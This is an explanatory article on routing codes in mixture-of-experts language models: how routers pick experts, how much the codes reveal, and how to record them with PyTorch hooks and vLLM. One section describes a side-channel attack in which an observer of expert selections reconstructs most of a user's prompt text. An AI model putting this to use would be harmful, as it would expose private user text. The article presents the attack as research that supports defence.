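# Discrete routing codes in mixture-of-experts language models: what they are and how they are probed

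## How a mixture-of-experts model chooses experts

A mixture-of-experts language model is a neural network for text that contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts. A small component, the router, selects a few of them to run on each piece of text. The model can therefore have far more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) than it uses at any one step, so its capacity grows faster than the computation it needs. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) introduced the modern form of this design, which is now standard in large language models.

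A routing code is the list of experts that ran for a given piece of text at a given layer of the network. It consists of a few whole numbers, which are easier for people to read than the long lists of real numbers that make up nearly everything else inside a language model. Researchers have therefore tried to infer a model's behaviour from its routing codes, and to change the behaviour by changing the codes.

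### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (2,048 by default in Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5 Moe* documentation), and passes the vector through a stack of layers. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. In each layer, attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. Each step adds its result to the vector rather than replacing it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

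In an ordinary, "dense" model, every token passes through the same feed-forward network at a given layer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that network with a set of expert networks and a router.

### One token through one layer

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, write the router as g = Ph, where h is the token's hidden state and P is a learned matrix with one row per expert. Multiplying a row by h gives one number, that expert's router logit, and g is the list of all the logits. Because the map is linear, similar hidden states get similar logits.

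Suppose a toy layer has 8 experts and runs 2 of them per token (k = 2), and a token's hidden state is h = (2, 1). The router's row for expert 3 is (1, 0.5), so that expert's logit is 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. The router computes the other logits the same way. A softmax then turns the logits into shares that add up to one by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum.

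| Expert | Router row | Router logit | Share over all 8 | Gate weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0) | 1.0 | 0.12 | – |
| 2 | (−0.5, 1) | 0.0 | 0.04 | – |
| 3 | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| 4 | (0, −1) | −1.0 | 0.02 | – |
| 5 | (−1, 0.5) | −1.5 | 0.01 | – |
| 6 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 7 | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.07 | – |
| 8 | (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | 0.03 | – |

Top-k routing keeps the k highest logits, so experts 3 and 6 run for this token and the other six do not. The layer then combines the two outputs using gate weights, here 0.73 for expert 3 and 0.27 for expert 6. If expert 3 returns (1, 0) and expert 6 returns (−1, 2), the weighted sum is 0.73 × (1, 0) + 0.27 × (−1, 2), or about (0.46, 0.54), which the layer adds to the token's hidden state. The token's routing code is the set {3, 6}. The same router would give a second token with hidden state (−1, 2) the code {2,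 5}.

Models differ in how they compute the gate weights. Some use the shares over all the experts directly, which in the toy layer would be 0.52 and 0.19. Others rescale the selected shares to add up to one, which gives the 0.73 and 0.27 in the table. ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts*, explain that without rescaling, the layer's output shrinks when the router spreads its probability thinly, because the selected experts then hold only a small part of that probability. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a softmax over the selected experts only, which gives the same weights as rescaling. The same experts run in each case, so the routing code does not depend on how the weights are computed.

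The model repeats this process for every token at every layer. Each layer has its own router and experts, so expert 3 at one layer is unrelated to expert 3 at the next.

The router picks the same number of experts, k, for every token, though some tokens need fewer than others. In *Route Expert by Sequence, Not by Token*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) cut the number of experts per token in OLMoE, a small open model, from its usual 8 to 6 or 4 and measured how much the probability of each next token changed. It hardly changed for about 60 percent of tokens but changed sharply for some 10 to 15 percent, mostly content words that influence the topic. A code of eight experts can therefore include several that made little difference to the prediction.

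### Why training spreads tokens over the experts

Without intervention, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. An expert that does well early in training gets more tokens, improves by training on them, and so gets still more, while the other experts get almost none. ElKady and colleagues give the example of a model with 128 experts that effectively uses only a handful. Uneven routing also causes a hardware problem, because developers place experts on different chips and one overloaded expert can delay the whole layer.

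The usual remedy for uneven routing is a load-balancing loss, a penalty added during training. For each expert i, let fᵢ be the fraction of tokens it receives and pᵢ the average probability the router gives it. *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) gives the common form as the number of experts times the sum of all the products fᵢ × pᵢ. With 8 experts and one expert per token, perfectly even routing makes every fᵢ and pᵢ equal to 1/8 and the penalty equal to 1. If every token goes to the same expert with full probability, the penalty is 8. Developers multiply the penalty by a small coefficient, 0.01 in *OLMoE* (2024), and add it to the main training objective. *OLMoE* reports that the model learned better with the penalty than without it, but also that the penalty limits the model's flexibility by forcing it to use all experts about equally.

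A router may send a token to an expert partly because the expert suits that token and partly because training pushed tokens toward that expert. The routing code does not separate the two causes, which matters when interpreting it.

The damage done by load-balancing pressure depends on the pool of text over which the developer counts fᵢ. If experts must be used evenly within each small batch, a batch that is all mathematics has to be spread over every expert, and none can specialise in it. Counting over the global batch, which mixes many subjects, lets some experts take a large share of the mathematics as long as others take more of the other subjects. *Demons in the Detail* (2025) compared the two methods and found that the global count produced better and more specialised models. On mathematical text, many experts in these models had selection frequencies above 0.2. Experts can therefore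 be used evenly over a training corpus but very unevenly on a single prompt.

Wang and colleagues studied how the penalty affects the router. Suppose every hidden state is the sum of a part common to all tokens and a part specific to each token. The common part pushes all tokens towards the same experts. In a simplified model with small logits, they proved that a router which nearly minimises the penalty must turn the common part into the same number for every expert. Adding 5 to all eight logits in the toy layer changes neither the selection nor the gate weights, so the common part drops out of the routing. They saw partial signs of this in gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained with such a penalty. Its hidden states grow more alike with depth, but after layer 11 the router's outputs do not grow noticeably more alike. They saw no such suppression in Trinity-Mini-Base, which balances its experts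 without a penalty. But Trinity's developers also used a different training algorithm, and its hidden states do not grow more alike with depth, so the comparison does not show that the penalty caused the difference.

Models that balance load without a penalty usually give each expert an adjustable bias. *Function Over Form* (2026) describes updating this bias in proportion to how far the expert's load is from the average, which makes overused experts harder to select and underused ones easier. Because of the bias, the experts with the highest raw logits may not be the ones that run. Some systems cap the number of tokens an expert can take from one batch and drop the excess or send it elsewhere, which can also make the experts that run differ from the router's first choice.

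Some models add a shared expert, which runs for every token regardless of the router. It is meant to hold broadly useful language patterns so the routed experts can specialize. Because it always runs, it adds no information to the routing code. In Qwen3.5, the shared expert has the same inner width as a routed expert by Hugging Face's defaults, and it runs alongside eight of them. The routing code therefore omits about a ninth of the expert computation for each token.

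### Prefill and decode

A model handles a request in two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens together, one layer at a time. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the tenth token's hidden state does not depend on the eleventh, and under ordinary top-k routing neither does its routing code. In decode, the model generates the reply one token at a time, passing each token through every layer to pick the next.

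To avoid reprocessing the entire text for each new token, the model caches the key (which later tokens match against) and the value (which they draw information from) that attention computed for every earlier token. The new token reads these cached keys and values, and only it needs to go through the experts. Routing during the prompt can influence the reply even though the cache contains no routing choices, because the experts that process a prompt token at one layer help shape the hidden state from which the next layer computes that token's key and value.

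In three of every four layers, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 use Gated DeltaNet, a kind of attention that needs less compute than standard attention. It summarizes earlier tokens in a fixed-size state that it updates as it goes, whereas standard attention keeps a growing list. Both types of layer end in a mixture-of-experts block, so all 40 layers have a routing code.

### The models

Five open-weight models recur in research on routing codes. Alibaba's Qwen team made three of them, OpenAI made gpt-oss-20b, and the Allen Institute for AI made OLMoE. In the Qwen names, "35B-A3B" means the model has 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token.

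| Model | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token (k) | Share selected | Layers | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 6.3% | 48 | none listed |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 256 | 8 | 3.1% | 40 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 256 | 8 | 3.1% | 40 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | 12.5% | 24 | none listed |
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 12.5% | 16 | none listed |

The figures in the first row come from Qwen's card for a later version of the model, *Qwen3 30B A3B Instruct 2507 FP8*, and *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) gives the same figures for the base model. The Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 figures come from Qwen's cards as AxionML and Unsloth's *Qwen3.6 35B A3B NVFP4* reproduce them alongside compressed copies of the models. NVIDIA's catalogue entry, *qwen3.6 35b a3b* (2026), lists the same expert counts for Qwen3.6. The number of experts and k for gpt-oss-20b come from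 OpenAI's model card. Its layer count and the OLMoE row come from *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026).

A user on Qwen's model repository pointed out that Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 have identical layouts and asked whether the newer model is the older one with more training. If so, an expert with a given index might function similarly in both. The matching layout alone does not show that the experts are similar, because an expert's function depends on training.

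### Other ways to route

Top-k token routing is one of several sparse schemes, and each would leave a different record. In a grid with a row for every token, a column for every expert and a tick wherever an expert runs, top-k routing puts exactly k ticks in each row. In expert-choice routing, each expert picks a fixed number of tokens, which fixes the ticks per column. A token's code can therefore be long, short or empty, and it depends on which other tokens were competing. Wen and colleagues' proposal fixes only the total number of ticks for a whole text and guarantees each token at least one expert. Vector-quantised routing replaces the competition between scores with a codebook, which is a learned list of reference vectors. *On the Role of Discrete Representation in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (Do, Pham and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that finds the codebook entry nearest to the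 token's vector and divides the entry's index by the number of experts. The remainder is the number of the chosen expert. With 8 experts, entries 3 and 11 both lead to expert 3, so the natural record is the codebook index, which can carry more information than the expert's number. During pre-training the model also runs an ordinary top-k branch, and a full record would need both the index and the top-k choices.

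Reading any of these records from the model itself requires access to its internals, which outsiders have only when the weights are open. Alibaba Cloud released the weights of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in April 2026, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and log its routers. When a developer keeps a model's weights private, outside researchers can study only the text it produces.

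## What a routing code contains and how much it reveals

For one token t at one layer ℓ, the routing code is a set I(ℓ, t) of exactly k expert numbers from the n experts in that layer. The set has no order, so {3, 6} and {6, 3} are the same code. A token's full code is the list of its sets from the first layer to the last, and a text's routing trace is the grid of these sets, with a row for each layer and a column for each token. *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) uses this definition. A token's full code has 96 expert numbers in gpt-oss-20b, which runs 4 experts at each of 24 layers, and 384 in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

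### Other forms of the record

Researchers also store routing decisions in forms that keep either more or less information than the set. The table shows these forms for the toy layer's first token, which has hidden state (2, 1).

| Record | Value for the toy token | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Router logits | (1.0, 0.0, 2.5, −1.0, −1.5, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5) | Anything in the hidden state that does not affect the scores |
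| Set with gate weights | 3: 0.73, 6: 0.27 | Also the scores of the six experts that did not run |
| Set | {3, 6} | Also how much each selected expert contributed |
| Binary vector | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | The same as the set |
| Top-1 expert | 3 | Also expert 6 |

The binary vector holds the same information as the set of selected experts but is easier to compute with. Averaging the vectors of many tokens gives a routing signature, which is the share of tokens that used each expert. Logits contain much more information, because they also show how close each unselected expert came to being selected. *Routes of Reasoning* (Wang, Fayyaz and Peng, 2026) uses "routing trace" for the logits, sets and gate weights together, so a result about routing traces in this sense may depend on information that the codes lack.

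*Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues, 2026) records only the top-scoring expert at each layer. The paper's main models run 4 of 16 experts per token, so this top-1 path omits three of the four experts that ran, but it gives each token a single path that is easy to count. Other studies pool the codes of neighbouring tokens into one set. Pooling the toy layer's {3, 6} and {2, 5} gives {2, 3, 5, 6}, which no longer records which experts ran together or how often.

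The plain set of selected experts doesn't show how close the decision was. If the last expert selected and the first one rejected have almost equal logits, a tiny change in the hidden state can swap them. Nuriyev and Kulp note that near-ties and hardware rounding occasionally flip a selection this way. Conversely, two tokens with quite different logits can share a code.

### The most a code could carry

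Information is measured in bits. One bit answers a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely, and picking one of M equally likely options takes log₂ M bits. The toy layer allows 28 different pairs of experts, so its code can carry at most log₂ 28, or about 4.8 bits.

In general, a layer allows C(n, k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) different sets. The average information in its code, called the entropy, reaches log₂ C(n, k) only if the router uses every set equally often. The entropy of several layers together is at most the sum of their separate entropies, and it reaches that sum only if no layer's choice helps to predict another's. For a model with L layers, this gives a ceiling:

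information per token ≤ L × log₂ C(n, k)

| Model | Possible sets per layer | Bits per layer | Layers | Ceiling per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 35,960 | 15.1 | 24 | about 363 bits |
| OLMoE | 4.43 billion | 32.0 | 16 | about 513 bits |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.43 trillion | 40.4 | 48 | about 1,940 bits |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 410 trillion | 48.5 | 40 | about 1,940 bits |

Nuriyev and Kulp give the figure for gpt-oss-20b and call it extremely loose. The figures in the other rows come from the same formula. Qwen3.5 has twice as many experts per layer as Qwen3 but eight fewer layers, so the figures for the two models are almost equal.

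The vocabulary of gpt-oss-20b has 201,088 tokens, so 17.6 bits are enough to identify any one of them. A single layer's 15.1-bit code is too short to distinguish every token, but the codes from two layers together could in principle do so.

### What real codes carry

Real routing codes carry far less information than the theoretical maximum, because routers use some sets of experts much more often than others and because layers repeat some of each other's information.

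Nuriyev and Kulp estimated the effect of uneven use in gpt-oss-20b by counting how often each set of experts occurred at each layer. The entropies of the 24 layers sum to 206 bits, an average of 8.6 bits per layer out of a possible 15.1. A router that chose evenly among about 380 sets, roughly 1 percent of the 35,960 available, would also have an entropy of 8.6 bits. The true total is lower because the sum counts information shared between layers more than once. Layers 1 to 7 share a lot of this information with one another. The middle layers, particularly around layer 11, share less with either end of the network.

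For Qwen3, *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* reports the entropy of single experts rather than of sets. In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base it was about 5.0 to 5.5 bits in most layers, on both English and Hebrew text, where perfectly even use of the 128 experts would give 7. At 5.5 bits per expert, a list of a token's eight experts in random order carries at most 8 × 5.5 = 44 bits, of which 15.3 (log₂ 8!) describe only the order. Uneven use alone therefore lowers the maximum information in a set from 40.4 bits per layer to 28.7, or to 24.7 if the single-expert entropy is 5.0.

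How unevenly a model uses its experts depends on the model and the text. *DBES* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured this on nine collections of text with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when a model uses all its experts equally. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B scored from 0.43 on general knowledge to 0.95 on legal text. DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, stayed between 0.10 and 0.31. Someone who knows that a text is legal can therefore already predict a good deal about which experts will run in Qwen3.

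Whole paths are harder to measure. Gu and colleagues trained a small model with 24 layers and 16 experts per layer, which allows 16²⁴, or about 10²⁹, top-1 paths. They recorded the paths of 7.18 million tokens and found 6.26 million distinct ones, with an entropy of 22.20 bits. In a second model, each block of four layers shared one router, and they found 5.11 million distinct paths, with an entropy of 21.14 bits. They concluded that tokens cluster into a small fraction of the possible paths and that sharing routers halves the effective number of paths.

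These counts support a weaker conclusion, because 7.18 million tokens can visit at most 7.18 million paths, a negligible fraction of 10²⁹, however a model routes. An entropy computed from counts also cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of tokens, here 22.8 bits. The estimate of 22.20 bits is so close to this limit that the true entropy could be much higher, and the true difference between the two models may not be one bit. The repeated paths do show some clustering, because a model that picked paths at random would almost never repeat one.

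A more informative experiment in the same paper limited the paths a model could use during training. After 5,000 of 400,000 training steps, Gu and colleagues listed the most frequent paths in a model with shared routers and allowed only those paths for the rest of training. With 500 paths, the model averaged 48.86 percent on eight benchmarks, compared with 48.71 percent without the restriction. It averaged 48.18 percent with 100 paths and 46.22 percent with 10. Specifying one of 500 paths takes only 9 bits. Much of the variety in this model's paths seems unnecessary for these tasks, but such a small model scores barely above chance on some of them, so the benchmarks might miss a real drop in ability.

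### Recovering text from codes

Entropy measures how much information a code contains, but not what that information is about. To test directly whether it includes the text itself, Nuriyev and Kulp tried to reconstruct a text from its routing trace. They considered an attacker who sees which experts ran but not the logits, gate weights, hidden states or outputs. This could be someone who hosts part of a model for others, or who infers the active experts from a chip's power use.

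They ran gpt-oss-20b on 100 million tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, in chunks of 32 tokens. The model generated no text, so all the codes come from prefill. They trained two decoders on the resulting pairs of text and codes, then tested the decoders on 10 million tokens from other pages.

The simpler decoder, a three-layer neural network, predicts a token from its full code. Its top prediction was correct 63.1 percent of the time, and the correct token was among its top ten predictions 84.3 percent of the time. The second decoder, a transformer, predicts a whole 32-token chunk from the codes of all its tokens. Its top prediction was correct for 91.2 percent of tokens, and the correct token was among its top ten predictions for 94.8 percent.

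The first result is more informative about the code itself. A decoder that sees a whole chunk can fill some gaps by learning which English words tend to follow which. It can also use the information that attention carries from earlier tokens into the codes of later ones. The 91.2 percent therefore measures how much a reader could recover from a trace, and part of that recovery comes from the predictability of language. The 63.1 percent is a minimum for what one token's code contains, since a better decoder might extract more.

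To test how exact the codes must be, Nuriyev and Kulp replaced a growing fraction of the selections with random experts. This made reconstruction less accurate but did not prevent it. The overlap between layers probably helps, because a wrong entry at one layer leaves related information intact at others. Nuriyev and Kulp recommend that companies protect routing records as carefully as the text.

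The attack has only been shown under favourable conditions. The decoders used all 24 layers, and Nuriyev and Kulp did not measure accuracy with fewer. They trained and tested the decoders on the same model, so the result does not show that a decoder would work on another model. They also did not systematically study how accuracy changes in texts of hundreds or thousands of tokens, where the same word can appear in many more contexts. They report no comparable figure for the Qwen models, whose codes have a higher ceiling, or for codes recorded during decode.

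### Telling behaviour apart from wording

If a routing code reveals the words, it can also predict anything the words reveal. For example, a classifier that detects refusals from routing codes may rely on experts involved in the decision to refuse, or on the codes for "I'm sorry". Its accuracy could be high in either case, so a link between codes and a behaviour has to be tested against what the text alone predicts.

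In *Is MoE Routing a Huffman Code?*, Tsao, Lin and Wang (2026) report that steps performing the same arithmetic operation use similar experts even in unrelated problems, and they call these codes independent of content. In their best match from Gemma-4-27B-A4B, a Google model, the two steps shared 87 percent of their experts. One step divides both sides by 2 to solve for x, and the other divides both sides by 3 to solve for n. The wording is otherwise identical, so it would explain the match just as well as the shared operation would.

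In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng had Qwen3-30B-A3B solve 330 mathematics problems, then split its written reasoning into 78,955 short segments. GPT-5.5 labelled each segment as planning, execution, restatement, fact, reflection or conclusion. The researchers then trained simple linear classifiers to predict the label from different inputs and compared their scores on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that weights all six labels equally and has a maximum of 1.

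| Input to the classifier | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Router logits | 0.709 |
| Input embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer) | 0.624 |
| Weighted word counts | 0.566 |
| Position in the reasoning | 0.124 |

The routers' scores thus predicted the label better than the words did. The routing classifier still scored 0.677 with the first five tokens of each segment removed, so its advantage did not come only from opening phrases such as "Wait". These classifiers used logits, but Wang, Fayyaz and Peng also trained one on how often each expert ran at four layers, information that the codes do contain. It scored 0.701 on new problems from the same dataset and 0.561 on other subjects.

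This shows that routing reflects more than a list of the words in a segment. The additional information could still come from the text, since GPT-5.5 assigned the labels by reading it. Word counts ignore word order and context, so a stronger text classifier might match or beat the routing classifier.

Another approach is to hold the token fixed and see whether the routing still varies. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) does this with the token that ends a Qwen model's reply, using ten problems from BRUMO25, a set of competition mathematics questions. The codes recorded when the model was about to produce this token still grouped by problem, and less than 5 percent of each code's nearest neighbours came from a different problem. The next token therefore does not determine the code. However, the model was processing the token before the end token when the codes were recorded,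 and that earlier token could still vary.

*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) applies a similar control to the individual neurons inside the experts. The neurons that mattered overlapped more within a domain than between domains, and 74 to 91 percent of that gap remained when the comparison counted only tokens that occur in all 18 of the paper's groups of text. This is strong evidence that context affects a model's internal selection, though the evidence concerns neurons rather than experts. Neither control separates context from behaviour, because changing the problem or domain also changes the surrounding words.

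### The Huffman-code hypothesis

Tsao and colleagues also propose a general law that routers use few distinct experts for common kinds of reasoning and many for rare kinds. They compare this to Huffman coding, which compresses data by giving common symbols short codes and rare symbols long ones. If four symbols make up 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of a message, a Huffman code gives them 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, which is −log₂ of each symbol's frequency.

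The analogy needs a definition of length, because top-k routing gives every token exactly k experts per layer, whether the token is common or rare. Tsao and colleagues split a model's written reasoning into steps at line breaks and count the distinct experts each layer uses over a whole step. Under their Frequency-Diversity Law, the average count ū(o) for steps of type o is proportional to −log p(o), where p(o) is the share of steps of that type.

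They tested the law on mathematics problems the models had solved correctly. They sorted the steps into four types by keyword. For example, "let" or "suppose" marks a step as setup, and "sum" marks one as addition or subtraction. They compared Gemma with Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Each cell below gives a type's share of all steps, followed by its average number of distinct experts per layer.

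| Type of step | Gemma-4-27B-A4B | Phi-3.5-MoE | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 37%, 37.3 | 30%, 11.6 | 41%, 58.3 |
| Add or subtract | 23%, 40.9 | 20%, 12.2 | 21%, 66.9 |
| Multiply or divide | 19%, 41.4 | 17%, 12.6 | 17%, 62.2 |
| Setup | 9%, 53.6 | 19%, 12.5 | 10%, 45.3 |

In Gemma and Phi, rarer types always use more experts, so the rank correlation is perfect. But each correlation is based on four points, and the chance of four points falling into a given order is 1 in 24, or about 4 percent, so the rank test cannot support the paper's reported significance level of p < 0.005. The number of experts is also not proportional to −log p(o). In Gemma, −log p(o) grows about 2.5-fold from the most common type to the rarest, while the number of experts grows only 1.4-fold.

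A more basic problem is the length of the steps. A step with more tokens has more chances to bring in a new expert, whatever kind of reasoning it contains. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MoESD*, give a formula for this effect. If a router picks experts evenly and independently, one token misses a given expert with probability 1 − k/n, and t tokens all miss it with probability (1 − k/n)ᵗ. The expected number of distinct experts is therefore

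N(t) = n × (1 − (1 − k/n)ᵗ)

Phi has 16 experts per layer and runs 2 for each token. By this formula, 10 tokens would use 11.8 distinct experts and 12 tokens would use 12.8, so two extra tokens could produce a difference as large as the whole range in Phi's column.

Real routers reuse experts for neighbouring tokens, so the number of distinct experts grows more slowly than the formula predicts. *The Limits of Speculation* (Amankulov and Mamatin, 2026) measured this in Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, which, like Gemma, has 128 experts and runs 8 per token. The median number of distinct experts per layer rose from 12.1 for 2 tokens to 30.2 for 11 tokens, while the formula gives 15.5 and 65.

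Tsao and colleagues report no control for step length, and their method of sorting steps probably makes this problem worse. A step counts as "other" only if it contains none of the keywords, which is more likely for a short step. The classifier checks for setup words first, so a long step that contains both setup and arithmetic words counts as setup. In Gemma, "other" steps have the fewest experts and setup steps have the most, as we would expect if only length mattered.

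Qwen3.5 contradicts the law. Its rarest type of step, setup, uses the fewest experts, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the correlation between rarity and expert count is −0.63. Tsao and colleagues note that the number of experts in Qwen3.5 rises in the middle of a solution and falls towards the end, so a step's position matters more than its rarity. They attribute this to redundancy among the model's 256 experts, most of which run at similar stages and for similar types of step. But they profile each expert with only 14 numbers, four for the types of step and ten for the stages of a solution, so experts that do different things could easily have the same profile.

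To test this explanation, they blocked about 10 percent of the experts at each layer, choosing ones whose profiles nearly duplicated another expert's. The correlation changed from −0.63 to +0.57, while accuracy fell from 93.6 to 91.9 percent. Blocking 20 percent gave a correlation of +0.53 but cut accuracy to 75.7 percent. These correlations again come from four points each, and even the original was not statistically significant (p = 0.37). Blocking also lengthened the average solution from 1,658 tokens to 1,899 at 10 percent and 2,339 at 20 percent, so the steps in the three conditions may differ in length as well as in routing. Comparing steps of equal token length would show whether any link between rarity and expert count remains.

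## How codes are recorded while a model reads and writes

A researcher can record a routing code without changing the model's computation by copying each router's selection before the program discards it. Matching each code to the right token and reproducing the codes are harder.

### Where to attach

In Qwen3, the router at each layer is a module called `mlp.gate`, which outputs the router logits. PyTorch, the library most researchers use to run open models, lets a user attach a forward hook to any module. The hook is a function that receives the module's output each time the module finishes. JulianHJR's *routing_capture.py* attaches a hook to the gate of every layer, runs the model once over a finished text, and saves the indices of the highest-scoring experts for each token.

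Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens and the reply has 50. In prefill, each hook fires once and receives 100 rows of logits, one for each prompt token. That pass also predicts the first reply token. In each of the next 49 decode steps, the model reads one reply token and predicts the next, and every hook fires again with a single row. Generation ends before the model reads the 50th reply token, so each hook receives 149 rows in total. JulianHJR's script suits only prefill, because its hook overwrites the stored codes each time it fires and would keep only the last row during generation. To record decode as well, the hook would have to append each new row to the stored codes.

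Hugging Face's Transformers library can also return the logits without a hook. When the option `output_router_logits` is on, the model's output includes a table of logits for each layer, and the user picks the top k from each row. Hooks depend more on the library's version. vLLM's documentation describes Transformers gates that return three items, the last two of which are the selected experts' weights and numbers. A hook written for a gate that returns only logits may therefore need changing.

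Recording logits is also unreliable in models that add a balancing bias or cap an expert's load, because the highest-scoring experts may not be the ones that run. A recorder attached after the selection step avoids this problem. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* describes one that copies the output of the function that selects the experts.

PyTorch hooks do not work in llama.cpp, a C++ program often used to run models on ordinary computers. Alderson modified its source code to output the experts used at each layer for each generated token, then animated the results. Alderson wrote the change with an AI coding tool and warns that it may contain serious mistakes. Comparing the modified program's output with that of a PyTorch hook on the same short prompt would catch gross errors.

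Serving engines, programs that run a model for many users at once, can now return the codes along with the text. In vLLM's *Routed Experts Replay*, a single setting adds one array of expert numbers for the prompt and another for each reply. Each array has a row for every token, and the row lists the selected experts layer by layer. The engine copies the numbers off the graphics chip while the next pass runs, which slows the engine by about 2 percent.

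These arrays need checking before use because some codes may be missing. An engine can save computation by reusing the cached keys and values of a prompt it has seen before, but the routers then do not run for those tokens. The vLLM guide describes marking these positions with −1. In Python, an index of −1 means the last item in a list, so a count that fails to exclude these entries would assign every cached token to the highest-numbered expert. If the engine interrupts a request and resumes it later, the method in the guide loses the codes. vLLM's newer capture code instead links each code to the memory location of the token's keys and values, so cached tokens keep their codes. The same setting can therefore produce different records in different versions of vLLM.

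### What to store

An expert's number fits in one byte, which can hold 256 different values. Qwen3-30B-A3B routes each token to 8 experts at each of 48 layers, so a token's full code takes 48 × 8 = 384 bytes.

| What is stored for Qwen3-30B-A3B | Bytes per token | 10,000-token reply |
|---|---|---|
| Expert numbers, 1 byte each | 384 | 3.84 MB |
| Expert numbers, 2 bytes each | 768 | 7.68 MB |
| Expert numbers and gate weights, 2 bytes each | 1,536 | 15.4 MB |
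| All 128 router logits, 2 bytes each | 12,288 | 123 MB |

The expert numbers for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B take only 320 bytes per token, because the model has 40 layers and the number of each of its 256 experts fits in one byte. Its logits take 20,480 bytes per token, more than Qwen3's.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, calculated that even the two-byte version takes only 1/128 of the space of the keys and values the model already caches. The total still adds up over many replies. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* used 310,400 replies, whose expert numbers and gate weights filled about 1.2 terabytes after compression, or roughly 4 MB per reply, with gate weights taking up most of the space.

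A text format is easier to inspect but much larger. *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Avinash, 2026) records the layer, the expert, the token's position and whether the token belonged to the prompt or the reply. OLMoE runs 8 experts at each of 16 layers, so one token produces 128 records. At 60 characters each, they would take 7,680 bytes, compared with 128 bytes for the expert numbers alone.

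Which form to keep depends on the research question. Expert numbers are enough for counting how often each expert ran. To record how close each decision was without storing all the logits, a researcher can store the gap between the eighth and ninth highest logits. At two bytes per layer, this adds 96 bytes per token in Qwen3.

JulianHJR's script computes gate weights by selecting the experts first and then applying the softmax to their logits, which is the form Ma and colleagues give for Qwen3. The script's comments describe the opposite order, with the softmax applied to all the experts before any are selected, and call the weights approximate for that reason.

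### Which token a code belongs to

When a model reads a token, it computes one code and then predicts the next token. A researcher can attach that code to either the token just read or the token predicted. Suppose the prompt is the single token "Roses" and the model replies "are red". At one layer of the toy model, the codes might be as follows.

| Pass | Token the model reads | Code | Token the model predicts |
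|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (prefill) | Roses | {3, 6} | are |
| 2 (decode) | are | {2, 5} | red |
| 3 (only if the text continues, or in a later re-reading) | red | {1, 6} | whatever comes next |

Each code can be matched either to the token the model was reading (read alignment) or to the token it was about to produce (prediction alignment).

| Token | Code under read alignment | Code under prediction alignment |
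|---|---|---|
| Roses | {3, 6} | none, because the user supplied it |
| are | {2, 5} | {3, 6} |
| red | {1, 6}, or none if generation stopped | {2, 5} |

So "are" has the code {3, 6} in one study and {2, 5} in another, although both recorded the same run correctly.

The choice of alignment affects what a result means. Suppose a classifier uses routing codes to detect the word "Wait" in a model's reasoning. Under read alignment, the classifier may simply be recognising the word, which the model has already read. A classifier that succeeds under prediction alignment has found something in the earlier text that leads to "Wait", because the model computed the code before the word appeared. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* uses prediction alignment, including in routing agreement decoding, its method for choosing among several replies.

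Serving engines usually return codes in read alignment. The test script in vLLM's *Routed Experts E2E* requires the number of rows to equal the prompt tokens plus the generated tokens minus one, which gives the 149 rows of the earlier example. The vLLM guide has an example with 100 rows for the prompt and 50 for the reply, one more row in total than the model needs to compute. According to the guide, the reply's array may also be shorter than the reply. It is therefore safer to count the rows before pairing them with tokens.

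A second kind of misalignment comes from storing the reply as text and splitting it into tokens again later. Engines often strip special tokens, such as end-of-message markers, from the text they return. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* reports that re-splitting the replies of gpt-oss lost up to seven of these tokens, so the tokens no longer lined up with the codes. Multi-turn conversations add more risk because the software around the model may drop old reasoning or rewrite a tool call before sending the history back. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), a system for training language models, avoids this by keeping the original token numbers from each turn and splitting only the newly added text.

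### Why re-reading a reply can change its codes

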